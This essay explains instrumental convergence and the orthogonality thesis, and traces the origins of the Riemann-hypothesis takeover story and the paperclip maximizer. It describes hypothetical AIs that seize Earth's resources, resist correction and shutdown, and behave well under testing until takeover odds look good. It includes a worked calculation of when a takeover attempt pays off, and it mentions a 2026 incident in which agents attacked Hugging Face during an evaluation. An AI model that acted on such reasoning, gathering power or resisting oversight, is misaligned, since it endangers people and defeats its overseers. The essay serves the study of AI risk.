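# Instrumental convergence and the origins of the paperclip maximizer

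## Final goals, instrumental goals and the claim that they converge

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same means. In research on artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the idea in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Its best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, so it turns the Earth into paperclips. Writers on AI risk use the claim to explain how a very capable system could endanger people even if nobody built it to be hostile. Their critics tend to accept part of the claim and dispute the rest.

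### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose a violinist hopes to join a good orchestra, a cook hopes to open a restaurant, and a farmer's son wants to keep the family farm going. Their ambitions have almost nothing in common, but all three want money and good health, because money pays for the violin, the lease and the tractor, and a long illness would set back any of their plans. Someone who knew nothing about a stranger's ambitions could still guess that the stranger wants more money, and would probably be right. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents in general, like these people, tend to share some instrumental goals even when their final goals differ.

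Whether someone has an instrumental reason to do something depends on the facts as well as on their goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of an umbrella. A walker who wants to stay dry has a reason to put it up. That reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes or if the walker would rather get wet.

An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without any urge or feeling. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file one, because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of much else they want, but nobody would normally say that humans have a drive to file taxes. Survival is a more complicated case, since most people seem to value it partly for itself. An AI designed without survival among its final goals might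 still act to stay in operation, because in many situations it could do more for its goals by being around later.

The idea is older than the worry about AI. Sharadin finds related ideas in Kant, who argued (on one common reading) that limited beings will sometimes need help whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. John Rawls built part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", the things a reasonable person would want whatever else they wanted. Those arguments support mutual help and fair cooperation, while Bostrom's warns of danger. They differ partly because Kant's argument depends on agents being too weak to manage alone, and a sufficiently capable AI might not be.

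### Three claims under one name

Discussions of instrumental convergence often slide between three claims:

- (a) Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals.
- (b) Capable agents will therefore pursue those means.
- (c) The result will be disastrous for people.

Bostrom's formulation joins (a) to (b) with the single word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates all three claims and names them Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that the case for AI catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while many writers state only Goal Realization.

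Claim (a) is the easiest to accept, but some definitions make it trivially true. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition. A free supply of birthday candles is useful in the same sense, so this kind of usefulness is not enough to predict that superintelligent machines will seek power.

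The step from (a) to (b) fails when pursuing the means would hinder an agent more than help it. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He also gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning its own mind would delay the delivery.

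One reply is that drawbacks like these would shrink for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about what the agent wants. That seems right for drawbacks such as lost leisure, but less convincing for the risk of failure, because greater ability would often reduce that risk regardless of what the agent wanted.

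Thorstad also objects that most agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his own, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with a single final goal would have no such scruples, so the force of this objection depends on what sort of goals real AI systems end up with.

Claim (c) also raises the question of how far an agent will pursue money or power. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money to a modest degree, but very few people who do so go on to seek control of the world. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw a comparison with nation-states. A state that seeks power need not destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

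*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies the extra assumption that (c) requires. An existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would thwart many final goals, including any that involve people doing well. To predict that agents will protect themselves even if doing so causes such a catastrophe, one has to assume either that they place no final value on things like human welfare, or that their other final goals often outweigh it. The prediction therefore depends on the content of the agents' final goals, although instrumental convergence was attractive because it allowed predictions without knowing that content.

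### Agents, utility functions and expected utility

The arguments over (b) are about whether a means is worth its drawbacks and risks, which decision theory has a standard way to quantify. An agent here is a system that chooses actions because of what it expects them to bring about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) similarly describes artificial agents as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A capable system need not be an agent in this sense. Gallow raises the possibility of a machine that plays chess and directs air traffic without wanting anything, but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

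A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

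Suppose an agent can choose between a certain utility of 5 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is more than 5, so the agent gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the same utilities for a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with 5 for being dry but encumbered, 10 for being dry with free hands and 0 for getting wet. In that example, the chance of dry weather is only 40%, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, and the person should take the umbrella.

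The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the same person rates the three outcomes 4, 8 and 2, the ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so leaving it becomes the better choice.

The same arithmetic shows how claim (a) differs from claim (b). Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of reaching a goal worth 10, and an extra resource would raise that chance to 80%. The resource is useful because it raises expected utility from 6 to 8. If getting it uses up 1 unit of utility, the agent is left with 7 and should pursue it. If getting it uses up 3, the agent is left with 5 and does better without it. Claim (a) holds in both cases, but claim (b) holds only in the first.

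The theory does not restrict what the utility function may reward. It can favour giving to charity, staying dry or the number of paperclips in existence, and saying that an AI "wants" paperclips may simply mean that its choices follow such a function. Tarsney stresses that assuming an agent maximises expected utility is an assumption about how it chooses means, not about what its ends are.

The expected-utility model is still an assumption. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four kinds of case that pose problems for it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently optimised system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser,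 because behaving otherwise would expose it to sure losses that optimisation would eliminate. Tarsney adopts the model but is sceptical of that argument for it.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one of two perpendicular axes doesn't limit its position along the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be very skilled at all of these and have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

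He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact without thereby acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume's view. It would be enough if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

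Bostrom also separates intelligence from richer notions of rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability determines what a powerful system can bring about.

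Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the risk argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". They argue that the fear of superintelligent AI escaping human control assumes a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis assumes a narrower skill at reaching goals that somebody has supplied. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds, so a mind that far surpasses ours could presumably do the same.

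This objection is fair against anyone who treats a superintelligence as a chess program with more computing power, but it is weaker against the thesis as Bostrom states it. Humans sometimes revise their goals, which shows that intelligent agents can do so. Refuting orthogonality would require showing that every sufficiently intelligent agent must revise its goals, and that the revisions all lead away from goals like counting sand. Humans are weak evidence for that, since they reflect a good deal and still disagree about what matters.

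Orthogonality and convergence are independent. Orthogonality concerns which final goals are possible, and convergence concerns the means that serve them. Even if an agent could want anything, it may still be possible to say something in advance about what it will do. Sharadin shows this by imagining a magic button that immediately fulfils one of the presser's goals. Agents with every sort of goal would have a reason to press it. Bostrom argues that things like resources work somewhat like the button.

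The worry about AI depends on both theses, because the danger appears when an agent's goals give no weight to people and it also has reason to take what people need. If convergence were true but orthogonality false, so that great intelligence always brought concern for people, superintelligent agents might gather enormous resources but would do so with people's welfare in view. If orthogonality were true but convergence false, a superintelligence might care only about the digits of pi and yet be content to compute them on the machine it already had.

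Even together, the two theses leave gaps in the argument. Orthogonality shows that strange goals are possible, not that they are likely, and Gallow observes that a system trained for a task may well be more inclined to want that task done than to want something picked at random. Tarsney therefore adds the premise that alignment, the job of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is hard to do with confidence before the system is in use. He also adds the premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be a catastrophic risk. It might disempower humanity, use its power to carry out final goals that are themselves ruinous, or harm people on the way to power so that they could not threaten it later. He is not sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, mainly because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

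### The cases

Each case below is examined for which of the three claims it supports. Marvin Minsky's problem-solving machine comes first, along with some earlier warnings, because it is already an example of a harmless-sounding goal that leads an AI to take over the Earth's resources. The paperclip maximizer follows as the version that became famous, and both its disputed authorship and its argument need clarifying. Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list of shared goals then generalize the story into a thesis. Stuart Russell's coffee robot narrows that thesis to one instrumental goal, staying switched on, for which a possible remedy can also be examined. The next case is a set of decision problems in which most goals favour keeping options open, and for which mathematicians can prove a version of the claim. Gallow's agent with randomly chosen desires follows because he uses similar tools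 but reaches a much more limited conclusion. Experiments on language models then provide evidence from systems that people use. The last case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, included because it was a real event with victims.

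## Minsky's problem-solving machine and the warnings before it

In the oldest of the famous examples, somebody builds an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and the AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers to help it find the answer. Writers on AI risk usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single straight line. Nobody has yet proved or disproved it, but if it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to what a known formula predicts.

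### What Minsky said, and on whose word

The attribution to Minsky rests mostly on one sentence in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (usually cited to section 26.3 of the 2003 edition). They write that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. They don't say when or where he suggested it, and Minsky doesn't tell the story himself in any known text. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, describes the idea only as "possibly" originating with Minsky, in slightly different words.

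There is better evidence for a similar remark about chess. Minsky chaired the doctoral committee of Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky said that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might, as a subgoal, turn the universe's resources into computers.

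The remark about the infant explains the remark about chess by showing that a subgoal can be far bigger than the goal it serves. A child who wants a drink ends up learning a whole language because asking works so well, and wanting something small doesn't limit how much the child learns to get it.

The word "perfect" also matters, because a machine that only has to beat its opponent needs little hardware by today's standards. But one way to play perfectly is to work out in advance who wins from every position, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has roughly $10^{43}$ of them. A computer examining a billion positions a second would need about $3 \times 10^{26}$ years. Perfect chess is therefore a finite task, but too large for any computer people could plausibly supply, so a machine with no other goal could use every computer it could get.

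Drexler wrote this down some twenty-five years after the conversation, and he is the only witness. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) again recalled discussing AI safety with Minsky around 1990 and said Minsky had told him to write the ideas up, but he didn't repeat the chess remark. Still, he gives a setting and an approximate date, which is more than the textbook gives. Perhaps Minsky made the point several times with different problems, or perhaps a single remark changed from chess to number theory as people repeated it. Two apparently separate reports of the same subgoal make it fairly likely that Minsky said something of the kind.

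Luke Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, concludes that by 1990 Minsky was already making the now-standard argument that acquiring resources, in ways that endanger humans, is a natural subgoal of almost any final goal. This goes well beyond Drexler's note, which mentions one goal and calls the takeover a "potential" subgoal of it. The Riemann story adds only one more goal, and computers are unusually useful for both. Minsky doesn't claim in either report that goals of nearly every kind lead to the same subgoal, as Omohundro would in 2008.

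### The afterword to *True Names*

Minsky himself published a different warning in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a science-fiction story about people who spend much of their time inside a computer network. Muehlhauser dates the afterword to 1983, but Minsky's "Society of Mind" version is dated 1 October 1984, and the printed afterword mentions the Macintosh, which Apple released in January of that year.

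Minsky expected programming as people then knew it to disappear. People would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the actual code. He saw three risks in this:

- People deceive themselves about their own wishes. They like to think that they know what they want and merely can't put it clearly, when they may have no single clear wish to put.
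- People leave the choice of means to a servant. The wider the range of methods open to the servant, the more room there is for accidents, and people may discover that it misinterpreted their goals only when it is too late to turn back.
- The "ultimate risk" comes from programs that people design to make themselves more and more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

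The warning about servants comes closest to the Riemann story, because the danger lies in the means. But Minsky doesn't argue there that any particular means would serve most goals. In his "ultimate risk", the machine's power grows because the programmers design it that way. They want a powerful machine, and they want to spend less effort deciding what to ask it for. None of the risks he lists involves an AI that gathers power because it needs it to prove a theorem.

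He comes closer when he writes about people. He says we use knowledge to gain "whichever ends we seek", and that we may first have to gain more knowledge to do so. This is claim (a), that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, applied only to knowledge and to human agents.

His fictional examples don't always fit his point. He lists the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, as a machine with "motives of its very own". In Vinge's story, the Mailman is a leftover government security program designed to run inside large computer systems, grow in power and protect them. It was taking over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners. One of the main characters explains that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do". The Mailman was following a purpose its designers had stated badly rather than one it had acquired itself.

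This fits the rest of the afterword better than Minsky's own description does. In the revised web version of *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky ends the passage on self-deception with a new sentence, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." A history of AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong also describes his 1984 worry as being about how hard it is to express what we truly desire.

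### From a finite question to the whole Earth

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so that its utility is 1 if it finds a valid proof or disproof and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then its probability of success, $p(c)$, where $c$ is the amount of computing it can use.

Nobody knows how much computation a proof would take. As long as there is some chance that it takes more than the AI has, extra hardware raises $p(c)$. A human mathematician would stop buying computers when the electricity cost more than the answer was worth, but the AI wouldn't, because its utility function doesn't include electricity, money or people.

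A machine may be able to settle the Riemann hypothesis in a finite time. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough search will eventually find a zero off the critical line. But mathematicians can't rule out that it is true and has no proof from the usual axioms. In that case, a machine searching for a proof would never finish, and might never establish that no proof exists.

So more computing is useful for this goal. Whether the AI should seize it is the question raised by claim (b), and the answer depends on the risk. Say that the AI has a 60% chance of success on its own hardware. If it took over the world's computers and factories it would have a 95% chance. If it tried and failed, people would switch it off, with only a 10% chance that it had already found the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the takeover works. The AI should try if

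$$0.95q + 0.10(1-q) > 0.60,$$

which holds when $q$ is above roughly 59%. If the AI already had a 94% chance on its own hardware, $q$ would have to be about 99%. An AI with this goal but little ability should therefore keep to its own computer, and so should a very able one with an easy problem. The example needs a hard problem as well as a capable machine, and the Riemann hypothesis is about as hard a problem as anyone could name.

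An AI that didn't mind waiting could run one computer for a million years instead of a million computers for one year. It would want more hardware only if the problem needed more memory than it had, or if something was likely to stop it before it finished. Over a million years something almost certainly would stop it, so patience mostly replaces the reason to gather computers with a reason to keep running.

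Drexler in effect tries to design the problem-solver without the danger. One of his examples is a superintelligent theorem prover that would work with the resources people assigned to it, finish by delivering an answer, and start the next task with no memory of the last. Its makers would also control what it learned. A system that knew a great deal of mathematics but nothing about language, politics or geophysics would be poorly equipped to plan how to seize the Earth. Drexler admits that several safe specialist systems might be risky in combination. Another practical difficulty is that developers have mostly not restricted what their systems learn, and the language models that now prove theorems are also trained on text about politics and geophysics.

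The limit on resources is the more important part of his answer. In the 2018 talk he described AI systems as doing what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". If the bound is part of the task, so that the AI's goal is to find the best proof it can with one computer in one week, a second computer doesn't help. But if its goal is to settle the hypothesis and somebody enforces the bound from outside, the bound is one more obstacle to a proof, and the calculation above applies again.

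### After the proof

If the AI finds a proof, it should no longer have a reason to take more computers, since its utility is already 1. This makes the Riemann example different from the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is never complete. But an AI that needed the Earth's resources to find the proof would have done the damage by then.

The AI also has a reason to carry on, because it can't be completely certain that its proof is valid. Suppose the usual checks leave a one-in-a-billion chance of an error. More hardware would allow more checking, and if nothing else has any value, even a reduction that small is worthwhile. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a reasonable agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed.

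The logic seems right, but it depends on a much stricter assumption about the AI's goals. In the example above, the extra computers were worth up to 35 percentage points before the proof. Afterwards they are worth a billionth, and the slightest concern for anything else, such as a tiny penalty for using electricity, would outweigh them. An AI with several goals might still be dangerous while looking for the proof, but an AI would have to care about practically nothing except checking for that goal to make it dangerous afterwards.

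### The version of 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, took up the example in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), two years before the earliest known paperclip maximizer. The book-length proposal describes an AI whose highest goal is to be friendly to people, and examines how this could fail. Section 5.2.6 describes a failure he calls a "subgoal stomp". In the Alignment Forum's summary, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute, exterminating humanity along the way.

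Yudkowsky's version extends the destruction from the Earth to the solar system, but the bigger change is the theorem's place among the AI's goals. In Russell and Norvig's sentence, solving the problem is the program's purpose. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to value a proof only so far as it serves a higher goal, the good of people, so killing them to get one would plainly be an error. As the name suggests, the subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve.

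An AI that reasoned correctly about its own goals wouldn't make that error, so greater intelligence might help prevent it. But greater intelligence wouldn't help with the textbook's machine, which pursues its only goal without error. The textbook's version is therefore the better illustration of instrumental convergence, while Yudkowsky's is a better guide to what might go wrong in a design meant to put people first.

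### Wishes granted literally, and harmful subgoals

The Alignment Forum's entry also classes the Riemann scenario as a "Devil's Contract problem", a kind of problem found in much older stories. Minsky mentions Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw* in the afterword. These stories are about wishes granted literally. One can distinguish them from stories about harmful subgoals by asking whether a different wish would have led to the same harm.

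In Goethe's poem of 1797, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the word that stops it. He chops it in two, but then both halves fetch water, and the house floods. The house fills with water only because that is what he asked for, and it would have filled with firewood if he had asked for firewood. The apprentice creates the second broom by accident, whereas a broom that worked like the Riemann machine would have split itself on purpose, whatever it had to carry.

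*The Monkey's Paw*, by W. W. Jacobs, is a closer match because the harm comes from the means of fulfilling the wish. A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. But getting money doesn't generally require anyone's death, so the story gives no basis for predicting what would happen with the next wish.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied these tales to computers in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He considered programs that learn to play games, and what might happen if a general staff came to rely on one. A machine that learned war from a game with badly chosen rules might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including national survival. When people can't effectively interfere with a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put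 into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He worried that people would be unable to interfere because the machine might act before anyone understood what it was doing, not because it might have a reason to stop them.

The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that no one knows enough to word a wish so that it is safe to grant literally. To make a robot perfectly safe, its builders would have to know exactly what they wanted and needed, now and in every future circumstance.

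Some stories contain both kinds of harm. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. The interference follows from the wording of the order, but putting down resistance would also be useful to robots with many other orders. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) comes closer to the modern idea. Its central character is a program that learns to break into computers and spread. It comes to protect itself and gather resources, and it fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

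James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) also has both. It begins with a computer on the Moon that is asked to clear some ground quickly. The computer bombards the site and nearly kills the people there, whom the request hadn't mentioned. Alarmed scientists then put a more advanced computer in charge of an isolated space station and try to switch it off to see whether it resists. Such resistance would be a problem whatever job the computer had. The Alignment Forum's entry links the Riemann scenario to this novel through what it calls "emergent pressures".

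The Riemann story somewhat resembles the tales of wishes granted too literally, since the person who set the problem forgot to say that people should survive. But choosing another problem wouldn't help much. An AI asked to prove some other famous conjecture, or to play a perfect game of chess, would still have a use for the same computers. The older tales of brooms and wishes have no parallel to this.

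### Minsky on testing

Minsky doesn't seem to have been very worried. Later in life he called such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he expected people to test an AI thoroughly before using it.

Yudkowsky had offered a more careful version of that hope in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that observers should expect to see about a hundred innocent ordinary mistakes before one that made the AI unfriendly, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. If they had never seen an ordinary mistake cause a catastrophe, they could be fairly confident that none had. He added that this reasoning could fail if an error surfaced when the AI was clever enough to hide the problem from its programmers but not yet clever enough to find and correct its own mistakes.

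The Riemann machine would be harder to catch, because it has no error to find and doesn't need to hide anything. In the worked example, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 59%. On a small laboratory computer with no way out, that chance is close to zero, and the machine can best serve its goal by doing mathematics. Testers would see it work hard and cause no trouble, but with the same goal and good enough odds, it would attempt a takeover.

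Testers could respond by giving the machine a convincing opportunity to misbehave, as Hogan's scientists do on a space station. That is sensible, but Minsky's confidence then depends on how realistic and well contained the tests are. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking part in an evaluation.

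## The paperclip maximizer in 2003: who wrote it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention of an AI devoted to making paperclips in an email on 11 March 2003. Nick Bostrom described one at greater length in a conference paper that summer, and for years most reference works credited him with the idea. The two men draw different lessons from the example, so the question of who thought of it first has become part of an argument about what it means.

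### The argument before the paperclips

Both men wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would radically improve human life. In March 1999 the list was discussing Yudkowsky's plans for an AI that would improve itself until it far surpassed people. A member named Billy Brown wasn't worried, because he expected such a machine to move on to exotic technologies so quickly that it would never concern itself with "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why not. If the machine were better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could end up dead unless people had made sure that the machine was ethical.

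Bostrom's reply already contains much of the reasoning that the paperclips later illustrated. The machine he describes doesn't hate anyone, and he doesn't specify its goal, since atoms would be useful for so many goals. Whoever first wrote about paperclips was adding an example to an argument that had been on the list for years.

### The email of 11 March 2003

Yudkowsky's email belongs to an Extropians thread called "who cares if humanity is doomed". Somebody had evidently credited hostile AIs with qualities that would make them worthy successors to humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected such AIs to have any of "those qualities" apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same thread he reportedly gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined mathematically,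 as an example of an effective, hostile and unconscious system.

The sentence leaves out nearly everything that people now associate with the paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the AI came to want paperclips, what it would do to get them or what would happen to the people in its way. He also doesn't present the idea as new, which might mean that he had used it before. But a reader new to the example would still have understood it, because an endless supply of paperclips is obviously not worth losing the human race.

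### Bostrom's paper

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey by Bostrom, contains the fuller version. He reportedly presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Reportedly, an archived copy of his home page from 29 July lacks the paper and one from 5 August includes it.

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He writes that people rarely make willing slaves, but an AI could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no desire to revolt. It could equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would then "resist with all its might" any attempt to change it. This is an early form of what he later named the orthogonality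 thesis.

He returns to the example when he lists ways a project to build a superintelligence could go wrong. The creators might build the superintelligence to serve only a small group. Or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals and produce an AI that turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He adds a subtler failure, in which the AI creates a world that we might now think desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

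Between these two passages, Bostrom explains why an AI would protect its goal. An agent judges any change to itself by the goal it has at the time. If it wants X, and coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom presents this mainly as good news, because an AI that starts out friendly should stay friendly, just as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. He limits the argument to agents with one clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have. The same reasoning explains why the paperclip AI would fight any attempt to correct it.

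The paper therefore contains two of the instrumental goals that Bostrom would list in 2012: keeping one's goals and acquiring resources. He gives a general argument for the first but only the paperclip story for the second, and he does not yet claim that most other goals would lead to the same behaviour.

Despite the danger in the paperclip story, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimize overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought someone would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to take that risk anyway. He also thought a superintelligence could help people avoid the separate danger of advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both technologies.

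As an invented example, suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Building superintelligence first then carries a total risk of 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the total risk is 28%. But this comparison assumes that waiting doesn't change the risk from superintelligence. If the extra years allowed researchers to halve that risk to 10%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The total risk would then be 19%, so waiting would be slightly safer. Bostrom asks for great care, but he doesn't consider how much safer a delay might make the design.

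### What the dates can settle

Yudkowsky sent his email a little under five months before the paper appeared online, so he can't have taken the example from the published version. Bostrom may still have thought of it first. Authors usually write conference papers months before they give them, so he may have had a draft by March, or may have been talking about paperclips before he wrote about them.

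One small clue suggests that Bostrom was still working on the paper in 2003. His reference list gives that year for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out in 2001, and someone who finished a paper in 2002 is unlikely to have written 2003. He could have added the paperclips either before or after the email.

The paper cites Yudkowsky twice, once for the "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out, and once for the idea that an AI's top goal should be friendliness. Bostrom credits nobody for the paperclips, though he could easily have cited Yudkowsky again if he knew the example was Yudkowsky's. But few authors give a source for an illustration that takes up half a sentence, and people forget where they first read things, so the missing credit is only slight evidence that the example was Bostrom's own.

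### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed the example. In February 2018 the writer and podcaster Sam Harris asked him whether it came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," he answered, according to the transcript that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). He added, "It could still be Bostrom." At his request someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and if it did begin there, he was the first to write "paperclips". The search could not have found an earlier use elsewhere, such as in an unpublished draft by Bostrom or in conversation.

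He also recalled that somebody had asked what right we have to constrain beings smarter than ourselves, since they would surely create something worthwhile. He said he replied that he feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function" that happened to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. The March 2003 thread sounds like a similar conversation, but the known email contains neither the random utility function nor the molecules.

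Yudkowsky seems to believe he wrote an earlier message with those details. In February 2023 he reportedly offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and suggested looking in the archives of Extropians or SL4, a smaller list he founded in 2000. Nobody is known to have collected the money.

Such a message would most likely date from the two or three years before March 2003. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that he had once mistakenly believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He would have had little reason to invent the paperclip AI while he still believed that. By 2001 he had changed his mind enough to write about an AI that destroys humanity for the sake of a proof.

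A forum user had an AI system search both archives, and it reported no mention of paperclips before that month. It also wrongly dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about them there on 15 February, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, which replied to a message that quoted an even earlier one. Since the search missed this exchange, it could have missed others.

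The February exchange began with whether distant copies of one AI would come into conflict. An earlier message, apparently Yudkowsky's, had argued that copies of an AI that turns "everything in sight into paperclips" wouldn't, since they would all want the same thing however much each learned. Keith Henson, another list member, thought that such an AI might start to consider what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally give up on fastening papers and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding paper, while Yudkowsky's AI valued them for their own sake.

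In the same reply Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This sounds like an AI whose builders chose paperclips, which is close to the version he told Harris was a distortion. The remark may have been a joke, but he was using the example loosely within a year of the first known email, so his memory in 2018 is an uncertain guide to exactly what he first meant by it.

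### Coincidence or conversation

Perhaps both men thought of paperclips separately. Microsoft Office had for years included an animated paperclip that offered people help they hadn't asked for, and anyone looking for a trivial goal for a piece of software might have remembered it. LessWrong users later nicknamed the maximizer "Clippy" after it, according to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry.

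Another argument for coincidence is that the two versions differ. In Bostrom's paper the programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, while in the account Yudkowsky gave fifteen years later, the AI ends up with a goal that nobody chose. But his email of March 2003 gives no cause for the AI's obsession, so nothing in it conflicts with Bostrom's version.

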